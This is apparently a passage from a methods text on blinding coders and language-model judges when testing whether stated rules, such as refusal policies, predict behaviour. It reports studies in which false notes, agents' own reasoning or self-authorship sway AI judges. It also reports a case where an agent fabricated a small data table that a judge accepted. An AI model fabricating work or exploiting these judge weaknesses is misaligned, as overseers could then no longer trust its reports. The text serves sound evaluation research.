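Clinical trials give better estimates of how much an assessor's knowledge can change a result. In some trials, one assessor knew which patients had received the treatment while another judged the same outcome without knowing. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials of this kind. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), they analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients, using the ratio

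$$\frac{\text{odds ratio according to unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio according to blinded assessors}}$$

In the first review, unblinded assessors' odds ratios averaged 0.64 times those of blinded assessors. Lower values favoured the treatment, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.64 figure was wide, from 0.43 to 0.96. A second review by the same group (2013) covered outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom severity. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by an average of 68 percent, with a confidence interval from 14 to 230 percent.

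The two assessors in a trial usually agreed about most patients, and in the 2012 review misclassifying a few patients was enough to produce the bias. The same can happen when an experimenter compares two speakers, such as two models. Suppose the models deserve scores of 80 and 76 percent, but a coder wrongly moves 3 percent of cases in favour of the first and 3 percent against the second. The scores become 83 and 73. Each is off by only 3 points, but the gap between the models has grown from 4 points to 10. High agreement between coders is therefore weak evidence that a comparison is fair.

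In a much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Helene Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. Contrary to expectation, trials without blinding did not, on average, report larger effects than trials with it. This might mean that blinding matters less than most researchers think. It might also reflect other differences between the trials being compared, since blinded trials may differ from unblinded ones in their patients, treatments or general quality. The reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors within the same trial, so those differences could not affect them. However, trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, and their organisers may have used two because they expected a problem.

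For stated rules, the comparison within trials is more useful, because the question is whether two coders would score the same speaker differently. The figures of 36 and 68 percent do not transfer, because they measure exaggeration of treatment effects, not the share of matching decisions. Clinical assessors normally receive the criterion for improvement in advance, but when a coder also has to interpret the rule, knowing the behaviour can affect both the criterion and the verdict.

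### Knowing how things turned out

Nearly all the biases described so far involve wanting some outcome or having a reason to favour someone. But a coder may know what the loan officer decided without having any feelings about her. In "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing an outcome is enough to bias judgement.

Fischhoff's participants read a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Participants who did not know how the war had ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent. The average was 57 percent among those told that the British had won, although they were asked how likely that result had been beforehand. Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and each outcome seemed more likely to the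 people who had been told it happened.

Participants also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their ratings depended on which ending they had been given. The coder who learns that the officer rejected someone over a single payment, and then finds the payment's eleven-week delay significant, reasons in much the same way. A coder who had not seen the decisions would also know about the delay, but might never think it important.

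In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still gave the outcome too high a probability. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment with 890 people and found the effect again, at about 0.6 standard deviations. The result suggests that a coder who has seen the decisions cannot correct for that knowledge just by trying.

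Fischhoff asked for probabilities, whereas a coder has to say whether a rule requires approval or rejection. People can raise a probability from 34 to 57 percent without changing their minds about anything specific, and in a clear case no plausible shift in probability would reverse the coder's answer. Hindsight should therefore have most influence on borderline cases, such as applicants with one late payment, where the choice of reading also matters most.

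Fischhoff's third experiment asked participants who knew the outcome to estimate how other students, who did not know it, had answered. The participants overestimated how likely those students had thought the outcome was. Asking how ordinary readers would understand a rule made law students' answers depend less on what they wanted, but Fischhoff's result suggests that it may do much less to reduce the effect of what a coder knows. A coder who has read the officer's 20 decisions and then tries to imagine how an ordinary reader would understand her rule is in the same position as Fischhoff's participants.

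## Blinding: fixing what the rule predicts before seeing the behaviour

People who know an outcome cannot ignore it when asked to, so the surest way to stop the loan officer's decisions from influencing how a coder reads her rule is to hide the decisions from that coder. *Blinding* means withholding information that could bias the coding, here mainly the behaviour. It works best with two people. The *rule coder* reads the rule and the applications but not the decisions, and the *response coder* reads the decisions but not the rule.

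### The procedure step by step

Before the officer decides on any test case, the experimenter asks her about the gaps in her rule. In the example with 20 applications, the gaps were how many late payments count as a history and what the rule requires for everyone else. If she says that she overlooks a single late payment and normally approves people she has no reason to turn down, that leaves only the one of the four readings that gave 90 percent, and the coder no longer has to guess what she meant.

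But a question can change what it is supposed to clarify. The officer may never have thought about single late payments, so she may make up an answer and then stick to it. A high score would then show that she can keep a resolution, not that she knew her own habits. Neutral wording helps a little. "How many late payments make a history?" is better than "You'd forgive one late payment, wouldn't you?"

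A language model tested in a fresh conversation, as in Mittal's audit, has no access to its earlier answer. But it may answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as a reason not to judge a model's account of itself from a single run, and cites evidence that asking for explanations can make models worse at the task. So it makes sense to ask for the rule separately, ask several times, and decide beforehand which answer will count. Mittal asked three times and kept the longest answer that was not an error.

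Mittal also piloted a version in which the model first described one request it would answer and one it would never answer, and then stated the difference between them. This would work for people too. The officer could invent an applicant she would only just approve and another she would only just turn down. This would show where she draws the line without using up any test cases.

Before seeing the behaviour, the rule coder then fills in a *prediction table*, which lists the response the rule requires in each case. If the officer had clarified nothing, the table would need a column for each of the four readings. It would have 20 rows, but here applicants with the same number of late payments can share a row.

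| Late payments | Applicants | Any late payment; approve the rest | Repeated; approve the rest | Any late payment; no prediction for the rest | Repeated; no prediction for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | approve | approve | no prediction | no prediction |
| One | 6 | turn down | approve | turn down | no prediction |
| Three or more | 6 | turn down | turn down | turn down | turn down |

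A coder working on this table never sees a decision that conflicts with the rule, and doesn't know which entries would help or hurt the officer. The table also shows that the reading in the last column covers only six applicants and makes the same prediction for all of them. The experimenter can add cases or drop that reading before anyone knows it gives a perfect score.

Filling in the table takes a lot of work. Twenty applications and four readings make 80 entries, and a second rule coder doubles that. The second coder is needed to find out how far the entries depend on one person's judgement. Disagreements between the two coders are useful because they show where the rule is unclear, and the coders can discuss them freely as long as neither has seen the decisions.

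Next, the experimenter locks the table by leaving a dated copy with someone outside the project or in a public registry. Locking prevents unrecorded revisions, including ones the coder wouldn't recognise as revisions. It also preserves honest mistakes, such as an entry in the wrong row. Someone who has not seen the decisions can correct these, as long as the original stays on file.

Coding the response is trivial if the officer ticked one of two boxes, but harder if she wrote letters. A coder who knows that the rule predicts a refusal may be tempted to read the offer of a smaller loan as a refusal. A coder who doesn't know the rule avoids this bias but still needs a list of categories, which can reveal the rule. For example, if the officer's rule says she asks risky applicants for a guarantor, the list has to include "asked for a guarantor". Using the same long list for every speaker in the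 study hides which categories matter for each one.

Finally, a program compares the table with the response coder's labels and counts the matches, so nobody can reconsider only the mismatches. The drawback is that the program gives absurd predictions the same weight as sensible ones.

### Mittal's audit as a worked example

Mittal's audit of four language models follows most of this procedure on a large scale. Each model received 11,874 test requests, for a total of 47,496 observations. SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied 450 requests, ten for each of its 45 categories, and 9,000 rewordings of them, such as versions in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages. Another 450 came from XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe requests, and 1,974 from OR-Bench, whose requests look harmful but are supposed to be benign.

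The judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, sorted the policies into types using only each model's answers to the policy questions. When a reply was hard to classify, the same judge used only the request and the reply, so it was blind in both roles. Using separate calls to one judge takes little effort, and the next section considers how well it works. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of the four models under test, although Mittal calls the judge external to them.

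The table shows the scores, with the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Score | Refused: harmful, original wording | Refused: harmful, reworded | Refused: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 56% | 19% | 30% |

These predictions follow from the type of policy and the source of the request, so they were not fitted to the behaviour. A policy of refusing without exceptions predicts a refusal for every harmful request. So does a policy with conditions, since the harmful requests don't mention the professional or educational purposes that would trigger an exception. A policy that also depends on phrasing predicts a refusal too, at least for the original wordings.

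The content of a model's rules therefore hardly affects the predictions. All 14,072 mismatches in the audit come from harmful requests, for which the only definite prediction is "refuse". A model that refused everything would score 1 in every category with a testable policy. o4-mini came closest to refusing everything, and refused even the OR-Bench requests whenever it gave a valid response. Its score of 0.800 may reflect good knowledge of its own policies, but a general readiness to refuse would produce a similar score. Testing requests that met a model's stated conditions for complying could have distinguished between the two explanations.

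### What blinding left open

GPT-4.1 stated a policy of refusing all requests in the category "Crime instructions (burglary)". In one test request in this category, a user wanted part of a neighbour's yard and asked how to tell him that it really belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 gave advice, and the audit counted this as a violation. But burglary means breaking into a building, so a literal reading of the policy predicts nothing about this request. A charitable reader might argue that the policy covers taking other people's property in general, though this is a stretch. The audit rightly fixed its prediction without looking at the reply, but the prediction was still doubtful.

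Similar problems arose in the category "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", which included requests for instructions on hunting tigers and for a list of endangered fish and how to catch them. Each model had stated a policy for the category's label, but nobody compared that policy with each request. A rule coder who had made that comparison could have entered "no prediction" for the yard and the tigers. Mittal inspected the five categories with the lowest scores and was satisfied that their requests fitted their labels, but this left the other 40 categories uninspected.

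Blinding also doesn't make the tests equally hard for different rules. The audit seems to have tested a policy on only the ten original requests in its category if the policy depended on phrasing, and on around 200 if it didn't. GPT-4.1 had 32 policies that depended on phrasing, with an average score of 0.636. If all 210 harmful requests in each category had counted, that score would imply more than 2,400 mismatches, but GPT-4.1 had only 1,879 mismatches of all kinds. With ten requests each, the score implies about 116 mismatches, or about 6 percent of the total, which matches the share Mittal attributes to such policies.

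Leaving out the rewordings is defensible, since a policy that depends on phrasing may make no clear prediction about them. But GPT-4.1 refused 67 percent of the original requests and only 23 percent of the reworded ones, so leaving them out made the test much easier for its 32 policies of this kind. When it claimed to refuse without exceptions, it scored 0.324, compared with 0.264 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.214 for Llama-3.3-70B. Its real lead over those two models is therefore probably much smaller than its lead in the overall scores.

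The treatment of vague policies matters even more. Counting o4-mini's 13 unclassifiable policies against it cuts its score from 0.800 to 0.568, and that penalty may be too small. GPT-4o, the second judge, found another 13 policies unclassifiable that DeepSeek-V3.1 had read as refusal without exceptions. If those also count against o4-mini and its average on the remaining 19 categories stays at 0.80, its score becomes 0.80 × 19/45, or about 0.34, well behind GPT-4.1. Both judges were blind to the behaviour, so knowledge of it cannot explain why they read these policies differently.

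### Two puzzles in the scoring

Mittal states that comparing predictions with responses involves no calls to a language model. Yet when a policy has conditions and a request is safe, the judge model classifies the request as meeting those conditions or not. This doesn't break the blinding, because the judge is given the policy and a description of the request, but not the reply. But deciding whether a request counts as "educational" is interpretation, and belongs in the prediction table, where someone could check it. Mittal reports how often a second judge agreed on the types of policy, but not how often it agreed on whether requests met the conditions.

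Mittal's report of no violations from XSTest is also puzzling. Mittal says that a model with a policy of refusing without exceptions violates it by answering a safe XSTest request, and there should have been some such violations. XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Llama-3.3-70B's stated policy was to refuse without exceptions in 36 of the 45 categories, and it refused 36 percent of XSTest, or at most 162 requests. Unless many of its responses were invalid, it must have answered at least 88 of the safe requests.

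The most likely explanation is that the scores left out the safe requests. In a worked example, Mittal says GPT-4.1's score for threats and intimidation covers 207 items, including some from XSTest. But each category already had 210 harmful requests, which leaves little room for others. If the safe requests were left out, the judge's matching of conditions had no effect on the results, which would also resolve the first puzzle.

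Mittal takes the absence of violations among safe requests as confirmation that the other violations are real. That doesn't follow if nobody scored the safe requests. But leaving them out may have made the scores fairer, because XSTest's safe requests resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. No sensible reading of a policy of refusing all requests for help with violence requires a model to refuse that question.

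### Strangers who follow the instructions

Psychologists used a similar design long before language models. In "Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples" (1989), Robert Mathews and colleagues had people learn to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The learners paused periodically to explain how to do the task to someone who had never seen it. Other people then attempted the task using only those instructions, and did better than chance but worse than the learners.

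These strangers acted as blinded rule coders, because they had to apply the instructions without knowing what the learners had chosen. A common interpretation of the gap is that the learners knew more than they could put into words. The strangers may also have misunderstood some instructions, which would produce a gap even if the learners had described their methods perfectly. Having several strangers apply the same instructions would help separate these explanations, since clear but incomplete instructions should lead all of them to similar answers.

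Two people can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each correctly judges 70 percent of strings as valid or invalid, they may give the same answer on as few as 40 percent. A faithfulness score therefore requires comparing answers case by case.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

The precision measure Chen and colleagues used in 2023 relies on the same idea, because annotators predicted a model's answers without having seen them. The predictions were right about 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues considered low.

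They also checked that their test could give a bad result. They forced models to explain the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. An experimenter could check stated rules in a similar way by giving the rule coder a few rules that belong to someone else. If the scores hardly change, the test is not measuring whether behaviour agrees with the rule. Mittal's audit would do badly on this check, because swapping two testable policies would leave nearly every definite prediction at "refuse".

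More recent studies compare predictions with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used five predictor models and found that between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. The predictors can share a bias, but a mismatch that all five find is not due to one predictor's peculiar interpretation. They also found that models' own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, which suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge.

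An explanation can also improve predictions without revealing anything about the speaker. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models questions about short passages and had a predictor guess the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering improved the predictor's exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for explanations they wrote afterwards.

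Much of that larger gain came from information about the passage. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to guess the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own. In one case, the reasoning showed that a passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but any competent reader would have declined too.

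A loan officer could also get a high score by reciting the bank's official policy, if every officer at the bank follows it. The experimenter can check for this by comparing her rule's locked predictions with a colleague's decisions on the same applications. If the predictions fit the colleague's decisions equally well, her rule may be true, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

### Sequential unmasking

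Forensic examiners compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. An examiner who has already looked at the suspect's print may see features in the smudge they would not otherwise have marked. In *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed that examiners interpret the trace and write down their findings before seeing the suspect's sample. Examiners could change their findings afterwards if they documented the changes.

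Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but no less biased. They suggested that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their findings but not delete anything. Examiners could also record how confident they are in each finding before they see the sample. They could then revise tentative findings fairly freely, but changing a confident one would be forbidden or would require a review by another examiner who was blind to the sample. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet for laboratories using a later, expanded version of the method.

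A prediction table could usefully record how confident the rule coder is in each prediction. The coder might be sure about the six applicants with three or more late payments and unsure about those with one. If the coder later asks to change a prediction marked "sure", the experimenter has good reason to be suspicious. Allowing additions but not deletions would work poorly for stated rules, because the coder who raised the officer's matches from 18 to 20 did so by adding two exceptions and deleted nothing.

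Forensic examiners must eventually see both the trace and the sample, because comparing them takes skill. In a test of a stated rule, a program can make the comparison, so the rule coder never needs to see the behaviour. If only one person is available, the next best method is sequential unmasking, in which that person fills in the prediction table, locks it and only then classifies the responses. This works almost as well when the responses are ticks in boxes, but with letters or prose the coder's knowledge of the rule could still affect the classification.

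### "It's hard to know until you see it"

One serious objection to blinding is that people often don't know what a standard means until they try to apply it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop criteria for grading the output of a language model that was asked to pick out the names of things mentioned in tweets. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns.

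Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They argue that people cannot completely settle their criteria before seeing outputs, and that more time might not help, because their participants were adapting the criteria to the model's outputs. If they are right, locking a prediction table may preserve a reading that the coder would later have recognised as naive.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) shows that drift can improve criteria or distort them. Dietitians, maths teachers, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for answers to questions about nutrition and algebra, before and after seeing three sample answers. One dietitian filled a real gap in her criteria by adding a ban on recommending the paleo diet, because a sample had recommended it. But another dietitian, after seeing a sample that began by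 calling a cereal a poor choice, added that answers should give such a verdict right away. Once the groups had seen the samples, their criteria became more alike, often because they described features of the samples. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting.

The objection applies less to coding stated rules than to grading. Graders are deciding what they want and are entitled to change their minds. The officer's rule is a claim she has already made, so changing "all" to "most" because she broke it too often would be fitting the reading to her behaviour. Graders also have to see the outputs they are grading, but a rule coder can read every application, including those with lost transfers or nine-week delays, without seeing the officer's decisions. Reading these applications should do much to clarify a vague standard.

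Sometimes a coder can't settle on a reading without seeing some of the behaviour, for instance when a rule uses a term that only makes sense once one has seen how the speaker writes. The experimenter can then split the cases at random into pilot cases and held-out cases. The coder sees the responses to the pilot cases and may revise the reading as often as needed. The coder then locks a prediction table for the held-out cases, and only the held-out cases count towards the score.

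If someone decides by tossing a coin, the best of five unrelated readings will match on average 68 percent of ten pilot decisions, as calculated earlier, but only 50 percent of the held-out ones. Similarly, if the officer turned down the applicant with the eleven-week delay for a reason unrelated to the delay, an exception for payments more than ten weeks late will probably lower her match rate on new applications.

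A good held-out score, though, shows that the officer's words predict her behaviour after someone who has watched her decide has revised them, so the coder may deserve some of the credit. One solution is to lock two tables of predictions for the held-out cases, one before the pilot and one after it. If the earlier table matches 80 of 100 decisions and the later one 88, the eight extra matches come from what the coder learned by watching her, so 80 percent is the better measure of how well she described herself. Another solution is to run the pilot on a different officer's decisions, so that the coder practises on realistic material but learns nothing about the person under test.

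Splitting also makes the score less precise. A score of 90 percent has a standard error of about 7 points with 20 cases and 9 or 10 points with ten. The split also has to keep related cases together. SORRY-Bench has 20 rewordings of each request, and a coder who has seen a model explain in one dialect how to remove a watermark would hardly be blind to its answer in another. The held-out cases can be used only once, because if the coder sees a disappointing score and revises the reading again, they become pilot cases.

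### Leaks

A blinded coder can still find out about the behaviour by accident, most simply when the rule mentions it. Someone who states her rule after deciding may write, "I turn down applicants with a history of late payments, like that plumber." An explanation of an answer often contains the answer, which is partly why Chen and colleagues had their annotators predict answers to new questions. Asking for the rule before the test avoids the problem. If it is too late for that, someone other than the rule coder can remove the remark about the plumber, and the experimenter should then drop the plumber's application from the test.

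A statement of policy can itself be an example of the behaviour. When asked about its policy on hate speech, o4-mini replied only that it was sorry but couldn't share that. A coder who reads this has seen the model refuse something, and may expect it to refuse other things too. A response can also reveal the rule to the person coding it, as when a rejection letter begins "As we do not lend to people with a history of late payments". Where possible, a program should extract the decision from the response and discard the rest.

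Style can reveal whether a person or a language model wrote a rule. Coders who believe that models are consistent, or unreliable, may then read the same words differently. A fixed format hides some of these differences in style. Mittal had every model complete the same sentence, with blanks for the main condition, any exception and whether phrasing mattered. An editor could instead paraphrase all the rules in one plain style, but paraphrasing involves interpretation. Someone who rewrites "a history of late payments" as "has paid late before" has decided, before the rule coder starts, that one late payment is enough. The editor should therefore also be blind to the behaviour, and should leave ambiguous phrases unchanged.

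The cases can also reveal the behaviour to coders. Applications may arrive sorted into approved and rejected piles, or an experimenter may have selected the ones where the officer did something surprising. A loan file may well contain a copy of the rejection letter, which a careful check of the paperwork is enough to catch. A coder who knows which model stated the rule may remember published results on how that model behaved on the same requests. Asking coders to guess the decisions can help estimate how much bias remains, as a later section discusses.

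## Language-model judges that see the rule and the transcript together

When a language model does the coding, experimenters often put the stated rule, a transcript of what the agent did and the agent's own justification into one prompt, and ask whether the agent followed its rule. An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files or sending messages. This method takes one model call per case and needs no prediction table.

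Suppose a bank has an agent that handles loan applications, and the agent has stated the loan officer's rule as its own. The prompt might look like this:

> The agent stated this rule: "I turn down applicants with a history of late payments."
>
> Record: The agent opened the applicant's file, found one loan payment that was eleven weeks late, and approved the application.
>
> The agent's explanation: "One late payment is not a history."
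>
> Did the agent follow its rule? Answer yes or no, and give a reason.

A judge could well answer, "Yes. The applicant was late once, and a history means a pattern." Suppose the agent had instead rejected the applicant, explaining that eleven weeks is a very long delay. The judge could just as well answer, "Yes. A delay of eleven weeks is a history of late payment." Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they mean the agent could not have broken its rule with this applicant.

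The judge interprets the rule and compares it with the agent's behaviour in one pass, then records only the result. Nobody can tell from the verdict how the judge would have read the rule if it had seen only the rule and the file. If each case goes to the judge in a separate call, its reading of the rule can also change from one case to the next. The agent then gets the same advantage as the officer who scored 95 percent because a match under either definition of a history could count.

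The agent's explanation adds to the problem because the agent wrote it to defend a decision, and it contains a reading of the rule. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge's verdict.

Asking a judge for its reasons doesn't reliably show what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an answer as recent or expert-written shifted judges' verdicts, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels.

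### A false hint about the verdict

The closest evidence is in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). Four judge models assessed about 980 completed tasks in file handling, databases, web research, terminal work and software repair. The judges were agents that could check the work by rerunning tests, querying a database or opening files. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

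Each judge assessed every task three times, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed each task three more times with a false note added to its instructions. The note said a domain expert had reviewed the work and had confidently reached the opposite verdict. If the judge had passed the task, for example, the note said the agent had left some requirements unmet.

The table adds up the results for the five kinds of task. The last column shows how accurate each judge would be if the note appeared only when the judge's own verdict was correct.

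| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

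The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it. Results also varied widely by task. Qwen reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks, while Sonnet reversed 10 of its 393 on software repair.

Every judge gave way more often when its first verdict had been wrong, so the evidence still had some influence. But Brown and colleagues attributed only about a third of the corrections to a new and decisive check, and attributed 29 percent to deference that happened to be right.

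Averaged across judges and kinds of task, the expert's note overturned 31 percent of correct verdicts, and a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned 11 percent. On four of the five kinds of task, the judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. In web research, for instance, the note overturned 53 percent of correct passes and 14 percent of correct failures. Hostile contamination may therefore be the greater danger with model judges, at least when something in the prompt suggests that the agent failed.

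Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds of error. In *over-trust*, the judge gathered the same evidence as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but failed the work because the expert had said so. In *hallucination*, the judge invented a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that the real files must be somewhere else. In *under-investigation*, the judge stopped looking too soon. One judge was told that an analysis of employee records was complete. It checked a table of 12 rows that the agent had made up, and never opened the real table of about 300,000 employees.

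A panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, attributed 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals to over-trust. The panel seems to have overused the hallucination category. Three people independently classified 97 of the reversals and found nine hallucinations where the panel had found 26. They attributed 73 percent of the 97 to over-trust, 18 percent to under-investigation and 9 percent to hallucination.

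### Judges that learn the outcome

The note in that experiment was false, but *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges true information about how the work had turned out. Agents had written tests meant to expose a known software bug, and judges scored how well the agents had worked. The researchers then used the real fix for the bug to check which tests were good. They evaluated the judges' scores by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

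The main judge, Qwen3-32B, had an AUC of 0.728. Telling it whether the agent's test had run, and whether the test had failed on the faulty code as it should, raised the AUC by 0.103. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring gained 0.071. Showing the main judge the real fix, or hiding the output of the agent's tools, had no clear effect.

The information made the judges better at picking out good tests. But their task was to rate the agent's work, and their ratings came to reflect a result that the experimenter already knew. These figures measure how well the scores separated good tests from bad ones, so they don't show whether the judges became more lenient. Yan and colleagues describe disclosing the result and disclosing the reference solution as defaults in evaluation software already in use.

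Later events can also affect the judgement of earlier ones. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) kept the judge model and scoring instructions fixed and varied only whether the judge could see what the agent did after the step in question. Seeing the later steps shifted the judgements of every model tested. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a previous score in the prompt also influenced the new one. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced this effect, though they were tested on only one combination of model and task.

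### Models that judge their own actions

A model may also have to judge itself, for example when an experimenter saves effort by asking it at the end of a conversation whether it kept to its rule. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate computer code for correctness or risk, and actions such as forwarding a confidential email for risk. They compared ratings when the code or action appeared as the model's own earlier output with ratings when a user presented it in a new conversation.

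Models were more lenient when the action appeared to be their own. In one comparison, they were five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw. They were most lenient toward bad work, which made their ratings less informative. When the models rated code they had written, the AUC for telling working code from faulty code was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. Letting one model reason more did not consistently help.

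Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. In the coding tests, the bias also largely disappeared when a different model had written the code, even if the conversation presented the code as the judge's own. The bias therefore arises when a model judges its own work in the same conversation where it did that work.

This is reassuring about Mittal's audit, because DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own output there in separate calls. It does not rule out a related bias, *self-preference*, in which models favour text like their own. Brown and colleagues suspect self-preference may explain why Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict less often than Opus 4.7 on terminal and software tasks, since an agent based on Sonnet 4.6 had done those tasks.

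### Did the judge reinterpret the rule?

These studies show that judges' verdicts are easy to bias, but not that the judges reinterpreted the rule. A judge can read the rule the same way and still misreport the behaviour, ignore its own findings or stop checking early.

Some of the reversals described by Brown and colleagues do look like reinterpretation. In one, an agent had to write three "distinct, non-empty" macros (stored sequences of editing commands), and two of those it wrote were trivial. Without the note, the judge marked every requirement as met and scored the work at 100. With the note, it wrote that the macros were technically distinct and non-empty but broke the spirit of the requirement, and it scored the work at 88. The judge had replaced a literal reading of the requirement with one based on its purpose, which lowered the agent's score.

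In another task, an agent had to support its answers with links to web pages. For one film it named the right Wikipedia page and added a footnote, but gave no address. Without the note, the judge accepted this in all three runs, in one of them because the footnote implied the address. With the note, it failed the work in all three runs, and in the example that Brown and colleagues print, it objected that the agent had only described the page. Here the note pushed the judge towards the literal reading. A judge could switch readings of the loan rule in the same way, in either direction.

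The classification had no separate category for such switches, so their frequency is unknown. The macros count as hallucination, on the grounds that the judge had invented a requirement, and the footnote counts as over-trust. The instructions told the classifying models to put stricter readings of genuine requirements under over-trust, so the large share of over-trust could include many switches or very few.

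The experiment also has a limitation that no reclassification could fix. The judges saw the requirements and the agent's work together, whether or not they had the note. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a hint about the verdict, not contamination, which is the effect of seeing the behaviour.

Some judges may pay little attention to the rule, in which case a biased verdict would not show how they interpreted it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept answers to health questions fixed and reversed the criterion for judging them. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent with LLaMA. These figures may overstate the problem. If a criterion changes from recommending a drug to advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both versions, so its verdict should stay the same. A language model also wrote the reversed criteria, and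 the researchers checked them by hand but did not report an error rate.

### An experiment with three conditions

To test whether a judge reinterprets a rule, we need to ask how it reads the rule instead of asking for its verdict. The same judge would fill in a prediction table for each rule under three conditions. In the first, it sees only the rule and the cases. In the second, it also sees the transcript of what the rule's author did. In the third, it instead sees another agent's transcript for the same cases, presented as the author's.

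The third condition is needed because any transcript might change the reading, regardless of its content, for example by making the prompt longer or drawing attention to practical difficulties. The condition also addresses the argument from Davidson that behaviour is evidence of meaning. That argument might justify a judge in adjusting the rule to fit the author's own decisions, since they could show what the author meant. But if the judge adjusts the rule just as readily to fit a stranger's decisions, the method would make almost any agent look faithful.

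Suppose the loan agent approved five of the six applicants with one late payment, another agent turned down five of the same six, and the judge reads the rule many times under each condition. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| What the judge sees | Readings in which one late payment is a history, if the judge fits the rule | The same, if any transcript makes the judge lenient |
|---|---|---|
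| Rule and applications | 50% | 50% |
| Also the loan agent's decisions | 20% | 20% |
| Also the other agent's decisions | 80% | 20% |

The first two rows are identical in both columns, so an experimenter who left out the third condition could not tell the two explanations apart. With b for the behaviour in the transcript, the gain from seeing it is

$$G = \text{score}(R_{\text{with transcript}},\, b) - \text{score}(R_{\text{alone}},\, b)$$

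In the first column, seeing either transcript raises the average match with that transcript from 50 to 70 percent, so G is +20 points both times. In the second column, G is +20 points for the loan agent and −20 for the other agent, which average to zero. Contamination in the judge's readings should produce a positive average across many rules and pairs of agents.

Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the experimenter has to repeat the first condition and check that the answers differ more between conditions than between repeats. All three conditions must also include the full application files. Otherwise a transcript could change the reading by revealing a fact about the applicant, such as the eleven-week delay, that the judge lacked in the first condition.

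*trajectory-judge* (2026) is a useful precedent for the design. It varied what a judge saw separately from what the judge had to do, and kept the answer format the same. The judge in this experiment should likewise fill in the same table under every condition. If one condition asked for a table and another for a verdict, the effect of the transcript couldn't be separated from the effect of the question.

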